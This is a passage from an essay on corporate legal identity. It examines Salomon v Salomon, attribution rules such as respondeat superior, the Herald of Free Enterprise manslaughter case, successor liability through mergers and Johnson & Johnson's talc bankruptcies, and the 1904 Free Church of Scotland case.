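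Strikes and a slump in the boot trade followed. Salomon raised £5,000 for the company from a lender named Edmund Broderip, who took over the debentures as security. When the company missed its interest payments in 1893, Broderip began proceedings, and the company went into liquidation. Its assets repaid Broderip and left about £1,055. Salomon claimed this money under the debentures, which ranked ahead of the ordinary creditors. The company owed those creditors more than £7,700, and they would get nothing if he succeeded.

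The liquidator argued, in the company's name, that Salomon should pay these debts himself. The trial judge agreed, reasoning that the company was merely Salomon's agent and so he had to cover its debts. The Court of Appeal also found against him, because it thought he had used the Act for a purpose Parliament never intended. The House of Lords reversed both decisions in *Salomon v. Salomon & Co Ltd* (1897). Lord Halsbury found a contradiction in the trial judge's reasoning. If the company was a legal entity, the business belonged to it and not to Salomon, and if it wasn't, there was nothing to be his agent. Lord Macnaghten held that a company is in law "a different person altogether" from those who signed its memorandum, even if the same people still run the same business and take the profits.

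The result was hard on the suppliers. Macnaghten said they had only themselves to blame, since they had notice that they were dealing with a limited company, though he also called it "a great scandal" that debenture holders generally took everything in a liquidation. Lord Davey thought Parliament had probably not foreseen the outcome. But the ruling makes it easy to count agents that are otherwise hard to tell apart. Judged only by who made the decisions, there was one agent, Aron Salomon, but in law there were two persons, with separate property and debts, because the family had filed the right papers.

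### Whose acts are the company's

A company can act only through people, so the law needs attribution rules to determine whose acts or thoughts count as the company's own. The first of these rules are in the company's constitution. The articles of Salomon's company let the directors exercise every power that neither statute nor the articles reserved for a general meeting of the members, and borrow up to £10,000 without the meeting's approval. A directors' vote to borrow £8,000 was therefore the company's decision, but a vote to borrow £12,000 would have needed the meeting's approval. The directors can then authorise other people to act for the company. If Brightstrip's board appoints a transport manager and she orders a van within her authority, Brightstrip has bought a van.

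Brightstrip's board did not authorise its driver to spill solvent, so holding the company liable for the spill requires another rule. In English civil law that rule is vicarious liability, which lets the farmer sue Brightstrip for its driver's carelessness at work. If the driver were a self-employed haulier, the farmer would normally have to sue him instead.

American law has a similar rule called respondeat superior, "let the master answer", and applies it to crimes as well. *Corporate Identity* (Diamantis 2022) traces it to Roman rules about masters and slaves. The rule applies whenever a corporation's employee acts within the scope of her employment and with some intent to benefit the corporation. Courts interpret both conditions broadly. An employee can be within the scope of her employment while disobeying a direct order, and her intent to benefit the firm can be secondary, confused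 or ineffective. The rule doesn't cover an employee who embezzles from the firm or mows her own lawn. But if a driver hits a pedestrian while speeding to make a delivery on time, the law treats the company as having hit the pedestrian too.

Diamantis argues that because criminal law forbids punishing one person for another's crime, a court that punishes a company for what an employee did must regard the employee's act as the company's own. Any employee, from the chief executive to a cleaner, can satisfy the three elements, so Diamantis concludes that each of them alone can be the whole company for this purpose.

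Diamantis illustrates the oddity of respondeat superior with four employees in one firm's human resources department. One hires by objective criteria, another unfairly prefers men, a third unfairly prefers women, and a fourth enforces the rules against discrimination. Under the doctrine, the firm hires fairly, discriminates against both women and men, and tries to prevent discrimination, all at the same time. Diamantis compares such a pattern in a person to the symptoms of a rare dissociative disorder.

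If the company were literally identical with each of the four, they would all be identical with one another. Diamantis says more cautiously that a company is "functionally identifiable" with an employee, which need only mean that her act counts as its act. Even that does not strictly follow from respondeat superior, because lawmakers may simply have made an exception to the principle that only the wrongdoer should be punished. The rule's origin suggests they did, since a Roman master could be liable for what his slave did without being the same person as the slave. A court also has to know which company employed the driver before it can apply the rule, so respondeat superior helps to establish what a company did only after the court has identified the company by other means.

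The hiring firm is also less incoherent than it sounds, because rejecting some women for being women and rejecting some men for being men were different acts. The contradiction appears when a court attributes to the firm its employees' states of mind as well as their acts, since the firm then prefers men to women and women to men for the same jobs.

Diamantis infers from psychological studies that ordinary people would be more likely to treat the firm as a single agent acting through all four employees. They might conclude that it hired fairly, since it took on as many men as women. He acknowledges there is little evidence about how people decide who belongs to a company. The overall balance would not help a woman whom the second recruiter turned down, while the legal rule at least gives her someone to sue.

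### A ferry with its bow doors open

Diamantis argues that the law identifies a company with any one of its employees but never with a group of them. His example is an English case in which, as he tells it, prosecutors charged a ferry company with manslaughter and the court applied respondeat superior. In his account, the court found that the crew's collective conduct was grossly negligent but that no individual's was, so it dismissed the charge. The record supports his general point but differs from his account in several important ways.

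On 6 March 1987 the *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge with her bow doors open and capsized. Douglas's *Master or Servant* gives the number of dead as 193. Lloyd's Maritime Law Newsletter's *Herald of Free Enterprise* counted 38 crew members among them, though Diamantis implies that all the dead were passengers. The decision that Diamantis cites came from a legal challenge to the coroner during the inquest, not from the prosecution, and the court only assumed that a company could be charged with manslaughter. The inquest jury returned verdicts of unlawful killing on 187 of the dead (Spooner 1995).

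In 1989, prosecutors charged seven individuals and the ship's owner with reckless manslaughter. In *P&O European Ferries (Dover) Ltd*, the company argued that only a natural person could commit manslaughter, though it accepted that a corporation could have a criminal state of mind. The judge, Sir Michael Turner, rejected the argument, but the trial collapsed in October 1990. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Manslaughter Trial in ’87 British Ferry Disaster Collapses*, Turner told the jury that there was not enough evidence to convict the company or five of the individuals. The prosecution then dropped its case against the other two, the chief officer and an assistant bosun, and Turner told the jury to acquit them.

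The trial therefore ended without any finding that the crew had been grossly negligent as a group, and the judge did not rule that the evidence against every individual was too weak. The best-known finding of collective fault came from a separate public inquiry under Mr Justice Sheen, who wrote, in a passage Kean quotes, that "the body corporate was infected with the disease of sloppiness".

The court was also applying a different attribution rule, the identification doctrine of English criminal law. Marson and Ferris (2019), in *Corporate Manslaughter*, explain that under this doctrine a company was guilty of manslaughter only if the prosecution could prove the offence against someone senior enough to be its "directing mind". They say the doctrine created many problems for prosecutors. Even if the jury had convicted the assistant bosun, his guilt would not have been P&O's. Under respondeat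 superior it could have been, since he was an employee at work. Whether an employee's offence counts as the company's therefore depends on the legal system.

Neither rule allows a court to add together the faults of several people, so Diamantis's point about groups still holds. The English doctrine also made small companies easier to convict than large ones. Godalming College's *History of corporate manslaughter* describes the case of OLL Ltd, which Peter Kite owned and ran. Four teenagers from its activity centre died on a canoeing trip in 1993. The court jailed Kite, who was directly in charge of the centre, and fined the company £60,000. Under *Salomon*, the company was a separate legal person from Kite, with its own debts, but his guilt was enough to convict it.

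The courts kept to the identification doctrine. According to a summary by the LCCSA, an association of London criminal solicitors, a 1999 ruling again required proof that an individual had committed the whole offence. In *Attorney General’s Reference No 2 of 1999*, the Court of Appeal ruled in 2000 that a company could not be guilty of manslaughter by gross negligence without such proof.

Parliament then changed the law with the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007, which came into force in April 2008. An organisation now commits the offence if the way its activities are managed or organised causes a death and amounts to a gross breach of a duty of care to the victim, with senior management's part being a substantial element in the breach. In *R v Lion Steel*, Gilbart quotes a charge under the Act that describes the firm as "being an organisation" and refers to the way it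 ran its activities. A jury can now consider how several managers together ran a ferry company, without first finding one of them guilty of manslaughter. This brings the law closer to French's view that a corporation acts through its structure of offices and rules.

### What the register entry does

Lawyers have three theories of what a corporation is, and each gives a different account of what the registrar did for the Pell sisters in 2012. On the fiction or artificial-entity theory, the registrar's entry created something new. On the aggregate theory, it supplied a convenient name for the sisters and the arrangements between them. On the real-entity theory, it recorded an organisation that already existed. In *Corporate Identity and Group Dignity* (2016), Tretyakov thinks the artificial-entity and aggregate theories can be combined, because a legislature could create a corporation that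 contains a network of contracts between its members. He thinks the real-entity theory is incompatible with both.

The best-known statement of the artificial-entity theory is Marshall's remark that a corporation is "an artificial being, invisible, intangible, and existing only in contemplation of law". *What Was the Dartmouth College Case Really About* (2021) criticizes scholars for finding "talismanic meaning" in this sentence and the next. Later in the same opinion, Marshall says that an institution's character comes from how and for what purpose people formed it, not from its incorporation, so a private school remains private when it receives a charter. This fits better with the view that incorporation gives a legal form to something that already has its own nature.

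*Salomon* fits the artificial-entity theory best. The company came into existence on 28 July 1892, when the registrar registered the memorandum, and Macnaghten said it attained "maturity on its birth". The family did not have to change how it made or sold boots that day. Registration created a legal person, but not necessarily a group agent. If the sisters had registered a company and then forgotten about it, it would have had rights and duties but no beliefs or aims.

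The 2006 Act's wording seems to favour the aggregate theory, since it says that the members *are* the body corporate. But that would make a company a set in Pettit's sense, so it would become a different company whenever its membership changed. An aggregate theorist could reply that the company's name stands for a web of contracts, not a list of people. But the contracts change too, and the natural way to identify which web is still Brightstrip's is to refer to the company.

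Limited liability is also awkward for the theory. If "Brightstrip" were only shorthand for the shareholders, the company's debts would seem to be theirs. The theorist can say that Salomon's suppliers accepted limited liability by choosing to trade with a limited company, but the farmer never chose to deal with Brightstrip.

According to the real-entity theory, people in a group check and balance one another's wills, so the group's choice may differ from any choice its members would have made alone. Pettit's three employees, for example, together adopted a policy that each of them opposed. The theory is also plausible for a chess club that has run its affairs for fifty years before registering. It is less plausible for Salomon's company, where one man could outvote everyone else.

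One Court of Appeal judge came close to making the theory a legal requirement when he said that the Act contemplated seven members with "a mind and a will of their own". The House of Lords refused to read those words into the Act. Halsbury did describe the issue as whether the company was "a real thing", but he immediately explained that this meant having "a legal existence". Cooke (1997), in *Turning points of the Common Law*, used Halsbury's phrase "a real thing" as the title of a lecture on the case.

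The artificial-entity theory is therefore right about the legal person, which exists because of its entry in the register. The real-entity theory may also be right about a group agent behind the legal person, if the people involved are organised well enough to form one, but the registrar does not check whether they are.

### What the law leaves to the company

Registration does more for identifiability than for the other three of Perrier and Bennett's conditions. Two companies can have the same owners, directors, office and trade, and the register will still list them as two companies. But if they share an employee, the register won't show which company the employee was working for on a given afternoon. To decide that, a court has to look at contracts and conduct, and then apply an attribution rule that may differ in another country.

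The law also treats a company as the same one through ordinary turnover. Diamantis notes that a company remains criminally liable after it changes its owners, replaces its managers or reforms its compliance programme. The rules are harder to apply to mergers and spin-offs. Ordinary judgements of identity seem less stable than the law's. In one experiment he reports, researchers described a school in Nazi Germany and asked whether it was still the same school after various changes. Participants were significantly more likely to call it a different school if it had replaced Nazi ideology with traditional subjects than if its administration had turned over. However, they may have been judging the school's character rather than whether it was numerically the same school.

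Diamantis has also proposed a stricter test for criminal cases. As Mansell, Ferguson and colleagues describe it in *Rethinking Corporate Agency in Business, Philosophy and Law*, a company today is identical to a past corporate criminal if and only if it retains the organisational shortcoming that led to the crime. This gives firms a reason to reform, but it can't be a test of numerical identity. Suppose a firm once polluted a river because of poor maintenance and evaded tax because of poor accounting, and has since fixed only its maintenance. By this test it is still the tax evader but no longer the polluter, even though the same firm was both. The test is more plausible as an account of when a company still deserves punishment.

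Consistency depends mostly on how a company organises itself. The law can make a company pay for some contradictions. If Brightstrip's board signs a contract for solvent in March and votes in April never to buy solvent again, the supplier can claim damages. But registration doesn't prevent contradictions, and attribution rules can add to them by giving the company the conflicting intentions of employees who have never met. To resolve them, the company itself has to set up and follow a procedure of the kind List and Pettit describe.

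Diamantis says that managers commonly divide responsibilities among several employees so that no one employee is likely to satisfy every element of a crime. A firm that does this may avoid conviction because no individual in it knows enough to be guilty. The tactic is less useful against a charge under the 2007 Act, since the jury can treat the way senior managers divided the work as part of the breach.

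## Mergers, spin-offs and closures: when a company is still the same company

Managers who want to protect a company by dividing up responsibilities have to do it before anyone commits an offence. Afterwards they can instead resign, merge the company into another, split it, sell its assets or close it. American law has rules for each of these changes, and an invented company shows how the rules fit together.

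Calder Solvents is worth $20 million and has 100 employees, 40 of whom work at a depot that disposes of customers' waste. In 2021 the depot's manager saves on disposal fees by having waste solvent pumped into a river at night, which is a crime. He is doing his job and trying to benefit the company, so under respondeat superior the crime is also Calder's. Suppose a court would fine Calder $5 million for it.

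### One offence and several reorganisations

In 2022 Calder's shareholders, who know nothing about the river, dismiss the depot's manager along with every director and executive. A court can still fine Calder. Diamantis's *Successor Identity* explains that respondeat superior has no exception for the misconduct of former employees. It gives the example of Volkswagen, which American prosecutors charged over its emissions fraud because of what former officers had done. At most, a prosecutor may count the dismissals in Calder's favour when deciding whether to bring charges.

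In 2023 Calder merges with Northern Resin, which has 900 employees and a clean record and is worth $180 million. The merger papers name Northern as the surviving company, so Calder ceases to exist and its shareholders receive a tenth of the shares in the enlarged Northern. American courts once compared a dissolved corporation to a dead person, and on that view nobody could have punished the crime after 2023. Courts and legislatures have since replaced that approach with rules from civil law. The Model Business Corporation Act is a template that the American Bar Association drafted and twenty-four states follow. Under its section 11.07, the survivor of a merger takes on the liabilities of every company that disappears in it. Courts have applied provisions of this kind to crimes as well as debts. In *United States v. Polizzi* (1974), a federal appeals court read New York law as making a merged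 corporation liable for its predecessor's crimes.

Northern is therefore liable for what Calder did to the river. The people who owned Northern before the merger hold nine-tenths of its shares, so they bear $4.5 million of the $5 million fine, although they had no connection with Calder at the time of the crime. They might have insisted on better terms if they had known about the crime, but the depot's manager had kept it secret.

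In 2024 Northern spins off the depot by putting the tanks, the lorries and the forty employees into a new company called Tidewell and distributing Tidewell's shares to its own shareholders. Under the spin-off agreement, Tidewell takes on all the depot's liabilities. For civil debts, such an agreement settles which company should pay, but the parent remains liable unless the creditor agrees to release it. Diamantis extends this rule to crimes by treating the government as the creditor. He knows of no case in which federal prosecutors have consented, and he concludes that they could probably charge Northern, Tidewell or both.

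He calls this the "likely legal result" but cites no court decision that reached it. The need for consent explains why Northern can't get rid of its liability, but not why Tidewell, which did not exist in 2021, should be open to punishment. He points to a federal statute on hazardous waste as a precedent, but the provision he quotes bars a polluter from transferring its liability to anyone else by contract, which also keeps the parent liable without making the spin-off liable.

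By one account, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen tried to use a spin-off in this way after its staff shredded documents about its client Enron. It asked the government to let it turn its Houston office into a separate entity, so that prosecutors could charge that office alone. The government refused. The legal scholar Kathleen Brickey, whom Diamantis quotes, argues that a spin-off would also have been a problem because the Houston office had no separate legal identity when the staff shredded the documents, so the crime could only have been Andersen's. By the same reasoning, the pollution was Calder's crime, not Tidewell's, and Tidewell is liable only if some rule passes the liability on to it.

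Northern could instead have sold the depot's equipment and contracts for cash. A buyer of assets does not normally take on the seller's liabilities. Hirschoff, Lawrence and Peters (2019), in *Successor Liability in Asset Acquisition Transactions*, describe the flexibility of such deals as a frequently cited advantage over mergers. But Financier Worldwide's *Inheriting the wind* lists four situations in which courts generally do hold the buyer liable:

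- The buyer agreed, expressly or by implication, to take on the liabilities.
- The sale was a merger in all but name (a "de facto merger").
- The buyer is a mere continuation of the seller.
- The parties arranged the sale to evade liability.

The second and third exceptions look like tests of identity. In a 1985 case, the court's test for a de facto merger included whether the owners, managers, staff, premises and business had stayed the same. Another court asked whether the buyer was merely "a new hat for the seller". Sharing a name is not enough. Corporate Compliance Insights describes a dispute over BPM Paper, which its founders first registered as Badger Paper Mills, Inc. The court still had to apply the four exceptions under Ohio law to decide whether it was the successor of an earlier Badger Paper Mills. These rules vary from state to state. According to Diamantis, only a minority of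 American jurisdictions pass on liability in a de facto merger, and Delaware, where many large companies are incorporated, generally does not.

Finally, suppose Tidewell is a Delaware company and its owners close it. Delaware's statute continues a dissolved corporation for three years, or longer if a court orders it, so that it can sue and be sued. Diamantis describes this as punishing a corporation whose identity has already ended. But under the statute, dissolved corporations "shall nevertheless be continued" as bodies corporate, so it is at least as natural to say that Tidewell still exists for this limited purpose.

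English law can retroactively reverse a company's end, which has no equivalent for living bodies. Under the Companies Act 2006, a court can restore a dissolved company to the register, and the law then deems the company to have continued in existence as if it had never been dissolved. If a company is dissolved in February and restored in June, the law treats it as having existed in March.

### Johnson & Johnson divides a subsidiary

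Northern survived its spin-off, but Texas law also allows a company to divide so that it ceases to exist and new companies take its place. The Texas statute counts this as a kind of merger. The old company draws up a plan that allocates its assets and liabilities among the new ones. Lawyers call it a "Texas two-step" when one of the new companies receives the unwanted liabilities and then files for bankruptcy.

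The best-known example concerns Johnson & Johnson, the American healthcare group. Tens of thousands of people had sued it, claiming that asbestos in its talcum powder had given them cancer, which the group denied. In October 2021 the subsidiary responsible for the powder, Johnson & Johnson Consumer Inc., divided in two. One company took over the consumer business and the old name. The other, LTL Management, took the talc liabilities, along with a promise of up to about $61.5 billion in funding from Johnson & Johnson and the new consumer company. Two days later, LTL filed for bankruptcy.

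In January 2023 a federal appeals court ordered LTL's bankruptcy dismissed because the company was not in financial distress. The judges held that LTL was a separate company both from the old subsidiary, whose liabilities it held, and from the new one trading under the old name. They therefore examined LTL's own finances, which included enough promised funding to pay the claims.

LTL filed for bankruptcy again in April 2023, within hours of the dismissal, after replacing the funding promise with a weaker one. A bankruptcy judge dismissed the second case in July. Johnson & Johnson then reorganised again and placed the ovarian cancer claims in a new company, Red River Talc, which filed for bankruptcy in Texas in 2024. In March 2025 a judge there rejected its proposed settlement, partly because of defects in how lawyers had collected the claimants' votes. Johnson & Johnson said it would not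 appeal and would go back to contesting the claims in the ordinary courts.

In 2022, a shopper would probably have said that the old consumer company was the one that had its name and sold its shampoo. Someone with a talc claim would have had more reason to choose LTL. In law, the old company had ended and neither new company was identical with it. A no-rival clause gives the same result. The Texas statute still formally prevents a company from escaping its debts by dividing, because every liability of the old company has to go to one of the new ones. The litigation was about whether claimants would be worse off with the liabilities in one company and the business in the other.

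### Does liability imply identity?

In his chapter on corporate identity, Diamantis uses the rules on criminal liability to work out when a company remains the same company. He relies on criminal law's ban on punishing one person for another's crime, which he calls the identity principle. A company remains criminally liable after changes of management or ownership, after mergers and probably after spin-offs. If it can be punished only for its own crimes, the law must regard the company that emerges from each of these changes as the one that committed the crime. On this view, a company "fully remains the same corporation" whatever it merges with or spins off, until it is dissolved.

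At least one court has used similar language, saying in *Wells Fargo & Co. v. United States* (2016) that an acquired company "continues its identity" after a merger. But Diamantis himself gives such remarks little weight, because he thinks that courts speaking of identity in these cases mean only that the successor is liable.

The inference fails for mergers. In 2022 Calder and Northern were two companies, and either could have sued the other, so the merged company can't be identical with both. A spin-off raises the same problem in reverse, because Northern and Tidewell are two companies and can't both be the one that polluted the river. It is simpler to suppose that liability can pass from one company to another than that the law contains a contradiction.

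The merger statutes are easier to read as transferring liabilities to the surviving company than as treating it as the same company that incurred them. The Model Act distinguishes the survivor from the other parties to the merger and gives it their liabilities. The Delaware statute makes debts enforceable against the surviving company "as if" it had incurred them, which would be odd wording if it really had. The lawyers could also have named Calder, the smaller company, as the survivor instead of Northern. The merged company would have been liable for the pollution either way, so its liability does not depend on which of the two companies it is.

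When a man dies owing money, his executor pays the debt out of the estate, and nobody infers that the executor is the dead man. But no court would imprison the executor for the dead man's crimes. This is the best point in favour of Diamantis's inference, because a fine is supposed to be a punishment, and punishing a substitute seems wrong in a way that collecting a debt from one does not.

Yet in his earlier article, Diamantis drew the opposite conclusion from the same rules. He argued that successor liability "bypasses the identity principle" and sometimes makes courts punish companies for crimes they did not commit. He also said that courts had uncritically borrowed the doctrine from civil law. If so, the doctrine is poor evidence of what lawmakers think about identity, since it comes from a field where creditors mainly want someone to pay them.

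The inference is more convincing when only one company is involved. After Calder dismissed its managers in 2022, no statute had to transfer its liability. A prosecutor could charge the company under the same entry in the register and rely on what its employee had done the year before. The law seems to treat Calder as the same company through that change. After the merger, by contrast, a prosecutor would need section 11.07 or a similar rule to connect Northern with the crime.

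### Punishing only those who inherit the fault

Diamantis wants to replace automatic successor liability with his test of criminal identity, which depends on whether the fault that led to a crime is still present. The jury would first identify which features of the predecessor caused or permitted the crime, such as a reckless culture or the absence of any checks. It would then decide which successor, if any, had inherited those features, and only that successor could be punished.

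He illustrates the test with a fictional bank, Fells Wargo, whose staff opened many accounts without customers' permission. The bank adds "Re-Established" to its name, forces out its chief executive and sells its wealth management division to another bank. Suppose the fraud came from a sales culture in which staff had to open eight accounts for every customer or risk dismissal. The bank is still liable, because a new name does not change that culture and replacing one executive rarely does. The buyer of the division is not liable, provided the culture never spread there.

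In Calder's case, dismissing the managers would not end the liability if the depot's staff still had to meet impossible targets for cutting disposal costs. If Northern abolished the targets and installed meters after the merger, the liability would end. If Northern changed nothing and then spun off the depot, the liability would probably pass to Tidewell with it.

Diamantis argues that this would encourage companies to investigate themselves. At present, Northern has reason not to look into Calder's past, because an investigation makes prosecutors more likely to learn of the crime, and reform does not reduce the penalty. Under his proposal, reform would remove the threat of punishment, though Northern would still have to compensate the victims. The danger is that a company will commit a crime, keep the profit, reform and then do it again. Diamantis replies that a company that has really reformed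 will not be disposed to repeat the offence. This is less reassuring if the same investors own several companies, each of which can offend and reform once.

Diamantis also considers letting liability vary by degree. If three faults contributed to the river crime and Northern corrected two of them, it might inherit only a third of the punishment. Numerical identity, however, has no degrees. He acknowledges in a footnote that his test would not settle whether a successor is the same company under contract law, and he suggests that identity may depend on the legal context. Even if Northern had a different criminal identity from Calder, a supplier whom Calder had not paid would still rely on the merger statute, which makes Northern pay without any inquiry into Calder's faults.

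### What people judge to be the same school

Part of Diamantis's case is that ordinary people would agree with him. His main evidence is *Normative judgments and individual essence* (De Freitas, Tobia and colleagues, 2015), which reports four experiments on when people think something has survived a change. In the fourth, 640 people recruited online read about the Iserlohn Institute, a fictional school in Nazi Germany that taught both academic subjects and Nazi ideology. Half read that academic subjects were the school's "real essence" and that the Nazi courses were a thin veneer. The other half read the reverse. In the story, a new rector then abolished one kind of course and kept the other.

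Participants read about one person who thought the school was still the same institute and another who thought the original no longer existed. They said whom they agreed with on a scale from 1 (the first person) to 7 (the second). These were the average answers:

| | Rector keeps only academic subjects | Rector keeps only Nazi ideology |
|---|---|---|
| Essence was academic | 4.45 | 6.00 |
| Essence was Nazi | 5.46 | 4.04 |

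People were more inclined to say that the original school no longer existed when it lost what they had been told was its essence. An earlier experiment in the series, with 234 participants, suggests that people assume a thing's essence is good unless they are told otherwise. Participants considered a country, a rock band, a university, a conference and a physics paper, each of which became either better or worse. They agreed more strongly that the thing had lost its identity when it became worse (5.67) than when it improved (4.99). What counted as worse depended on their values. In another experiment, conservatives were more likely than liberals to think that an organisation had lost its identity when it became more liberal, and less likely to think so when it became more conservative.

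The results don't support the contrast Diamantis draws between changing the curriculum and replacing the administration. A new rector took over in every version of the story, so the experiment can't show how much difference a new administration makes by itself.

The wording of the question also conflates character with numerical identity. The second person thought both that the school was "no longer the same" and that the original no longer existed. On average, participants did not clearly side with the first person in any of the four versions. If they meant that the original school had literally ceased to exist, its teachers would have lost their employer and its suppliers their debtor when the new rector changed the timetable. Participants were not asked whether the school still had to pay its bills.

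The preference for good features may have another explanation. A university that stops challenging its students has become worse, but it has also stopped doing what people think universities are for. Rose, Schaffer and Tobia ran four studies to separate these two explanations, reported in *Folk Teleology Drives Persistence Judgments*. They found that judgements about survival depended directly on whether a thing kept its purpose, and not on whether it became better or worse.

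Their work builds on an earlier experiment by Rose, in which someone gradually replaced all the parts of an object, such as a rowboat, and reassembled the old parts into a second object. People tended to identify the original with whichever of the two still served its function. Rose thought philosophers should dismiss such judgements because they come from a mistaken view of nature, in which even rocks have purposes. This objection is weaker for companies, because people do set them up for purposes.

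If people judge companies by purpose too, they would probably have identified the old Johnson & Johnson Consumer with the new company that sold its products, not with LTL, which existed mainly to hold the talc claims. One company would then have owned the business and another would have owed the debts. Purpose is also an unreliable guide to legal identity. If Northern gives up resin and starts selling insurance, it can stay on the register, and it must still pay for the resin it has ordered.

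De Freitas and colleagues used no stories about a business, a merger or a division. Diamantis notes that the available studies concentrated on groups such as universities and rock bands, and leaves to future work whether the results extend to corporations. A band's fans may care most about its songs, but a company also has creditors. Researchers could test whether this difference matters by telling people that a firm owes them money before asking whether it is still the same firm.

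### A company as a chain of memories and plans

Locke held a version of the memory criterion. Hume thought of a person as a bundle of perceptions connected by memory and causation, and compared it to a republic, which can remain the same while its members and even its laws change. Kribbe, in *Corporate Personality*, a doctoral thesis in political theory, applies this tradition to associations. He describes a person as a group of desires, beliefs, memories and traits tied together by a causal string, which consists of principles that guide action and obligations that the person recognises at both earlier and later stages of life. He argues that because none of this requires a body, an association can be a person in the same sense.

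Under a psychological criterion, Calder's memories would be its files, its beliefs and desires would be its adopted policies, and its intentions would be its plans and contracts. When the new managers arrive in 2022, they read the files, carry out the contracts and mostly keep to the policies, so the company continues. If they threw out the files and started afresh with the same registration number, it might be a new company by this criterion, although the register would show no change.

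On Locke's version, a company is the one that committed a crime only if it can remember committing it, so Andersen's staff would have been helping to make their firm innocent by shredding its documents. A version that requires only overlapping chains of memory avoids this problem. A firm keeps most of its plans and records from one week to the next, so the chain survives the loss of some documents.

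A psychological criterion can also give a different result from the statute in the merger. If Northern's board absorbs Calder's staff and discards Calder's policies, Northern has survived and Calder has not, which matches the merger papers. But if Calder's executives take over the merged company, and within a year all 1,000 employees are following Calder's plans and procedures, then by this criterion Calder has the better claim to have survived, even though it was a tenth of the size and the papers name Northern. Similarly, in a sale of assets, a buyer that takes on the depot's staff, customers and working methods may continue more of the depot's mental life than the seller does. The exception for a mere continuation gives this some legal weight.

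Dividing a company evenly recreates the case of Lefty and Righty. Parfit concluded from such cases that identity is not what matters in survival, since everything worth caring about can hold between one person and two later ones. Someone who accepts this could let prosecutors charge both halves of a divided company without claiming that either was the original, but would still have to decide how large the fines should be. If a court fined each half the full $5 million, shareholders who held stock in both would pay $10 million for the pollution of one river.

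Kribbe's emphasis on recognising obligations creates a further difficulty. Northern's directors may sincerely deny that the pollution has anything to do with them. If recognition were all that connected a company to its past, their denial would free Northern of responsibility, but the law holds Northern responsible whether or not they acknowledge the connection.

The psychological account also depends on institutions to determine whose memories are whose. If Northern sells Calder's old filing cabinets to a historian, she can read about every contract Calder made, but she doesn't inherit its memories or owe its suppliers anything. When Northern's staff open the same cabinets, they are consulting their company's records. The papers are the same, and the difference comes from the merger and the readers' positions. A person's memories belong to her partly because they are stored in her brain,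 but a company's memories need rules to make them its own. A psychological criterion therefore can't identify a company without relying on those rules.

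## A divided church and a dissolved state: who decides which successor is the original

When companies merge, the merger documents name the surviving company. Churches and states often unite or break up without a document that everyone accepts, and then it may be disputed which body, if any, is the original. After a Scottish church divided in 1900, two bodies each claimed to be the original, and a court decided which one was. When Yugoslavia broke up in the early 1990s, one state claimed to be the original, while its neighbours said that the original no longer existed. No court had the authority to settle the general question of which state, if any, was the old Yugoslavia, so it was left to other governments.

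### The union of 1900

The Free Church of Scotland began in 1843, when about a third of the established Church of Scotland's ministers left it. They were protesting against landowners' power to choose parish ministers, which the courts had upheld (Getzler 2013, *Faith, Trust, and Charity*). They did not object to state support itself. Thomas Chalmers, who presided over their first General Assembly, said they were leaving a "vitiated Establishment" and would gladly return to a pure one. The belief that the state should recognise and support a national church became known as the Establishment principle.

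The United Presbyterian Church held that church and state should be separate. It and the Free Church began to discuss a union in 1863 but gave up after ten years. Opinion in the Free Church then shifted. According to Cranmer's *Christian Doctrine and Judicial Review*, its Assembly called in 1875 for an end to the existing connection between church and state. In 1892 it also softened its commitment to the Westminster Confession, a Calvinist statement of faith from the 1640s, by denying that God condemns anyone to death "irrespective of their own sin".

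In October 1900 the Assembly voted for union by 643 to 27. Orr, in *The Scottish Church Case*, puts the Free Church's communicants at about 300,000 and the United Presbyterians' at about 200,000. He counts 27 ministers who refused to join, though a 1904 newspaper report gives 24. Lord Robertson, one of the judges who later heard the case, thought these ministers had a few thousand followers. The majority adjourned to meet the next day with the United Presbyterians as the United Free Church. The minority resolved to continue the old Assembly. A Free Church historian quoted by Cranmer says the minority arrived the next morning to find the gates locked and two policemen on guard.

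Six weeks later the minority sued for everything the Free Church had owned. The Scottish courts rejected the claim, and the minority appealed to the House of Lords. Lord Shand, one of the judges, died before the first panel could rule, so a second panel heard the arguments again. Orr says the first panel was evenly divided, which would have left the Scottish decision standing, but Cranmer calls this speculation. Orr also says that seven of the twelve judges who considered the case sided with the united church, but he can reach seven only by including Shand.

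On 1 August 1904 the second panel found for the minority by five to two. It declared that the minority were the "true and lawful Free Church of Scotland" and that the United Free Church had no right to any of the property.

### Doctrine, or the power to change it

Lord Halsbury, the Lord Chancellor, treated the dispute as one about a trust, which is property that some people hold for a stated purpose. Donors had given money to support the Free Church, so he asked what that church had been when it was founded. He said, as reported in Papers Past's *Religious Litigation*, that a church's identity "must consist in the unity of its doctrines". A court could only find out which doctrines the founders had thought important, not judge whether they were sound or important. To find out what the founders thought, he relied heavily on Chalmers's address, which the Free Church had circulated to attract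 support.

Halsbury concluded that the two churches had never agreed. One had held that the state had a duty to support religion, and the other that Christ had excluded state aid. In his view, they had merely worded their documents loosely enough for both sides to sign. He said that the size of the majority made no difference.

By Orr's count, all five judges in the majority held that the Establishment principle was part of the Free Church's constitution and that the church had no power to revise its doctrinal standards. Only three thought the church had also departed from the Confession's teaching on predestination.

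Lord Macnaghten, dissenting, accepted that the money had to go to its original purpose but disagreed about what the donors had supported. The people who left in 1843 claimed to be the Church of Scotland, freed from the state. He thought that a national church must at least be able to revise the declaration its ministers sign, and that the Free Church had kept this power when it left. Without it, he said, the church was "a dead branch and not a living Church". He also objected to treating Chalmers's address like a company prospectus. Lord Lindley, the other dissenter, pointed to the church's model trust deed of 1844, which provided for union with "other bodies of Christians".

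Halsbury's criterion, unity of doctrine, can't be sufficient. Some conservatives had left in 1893 over the declaration on predestination and founded the Free Presbyterian Church. They held to the Confession at least as strictly as the minority of 1900 did. By Halsbury's criterion they would have had an equally good claim to be the Free Church, although they and the minority were plainly two churches. The minority also had an unbroken connection with the old organisation, because they had stayed until the vote and then carried on the Assembly. Shared doctrine could help a court choose between two bodies that both had such a connection, but it could not make up for the lack of one.

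An unlimited power to change doctrine is not sufficient either. The united church's counsel argued that the Assembly could reject the whole Confession as long as it followed the Barrier Act. This church law of 1697 requires most presbyteries (the regional governing bodies) to approve constitutional changes. On that view, a church could vote to become a society of atheists and keep its property. Macnaghten did not go that far. He stressed that the United Presbyterians agreed with the Free Church on "all essential points of doctrine", so he too gave doctrine some weight, but he differed from Halsbury about which doctrines were essential.

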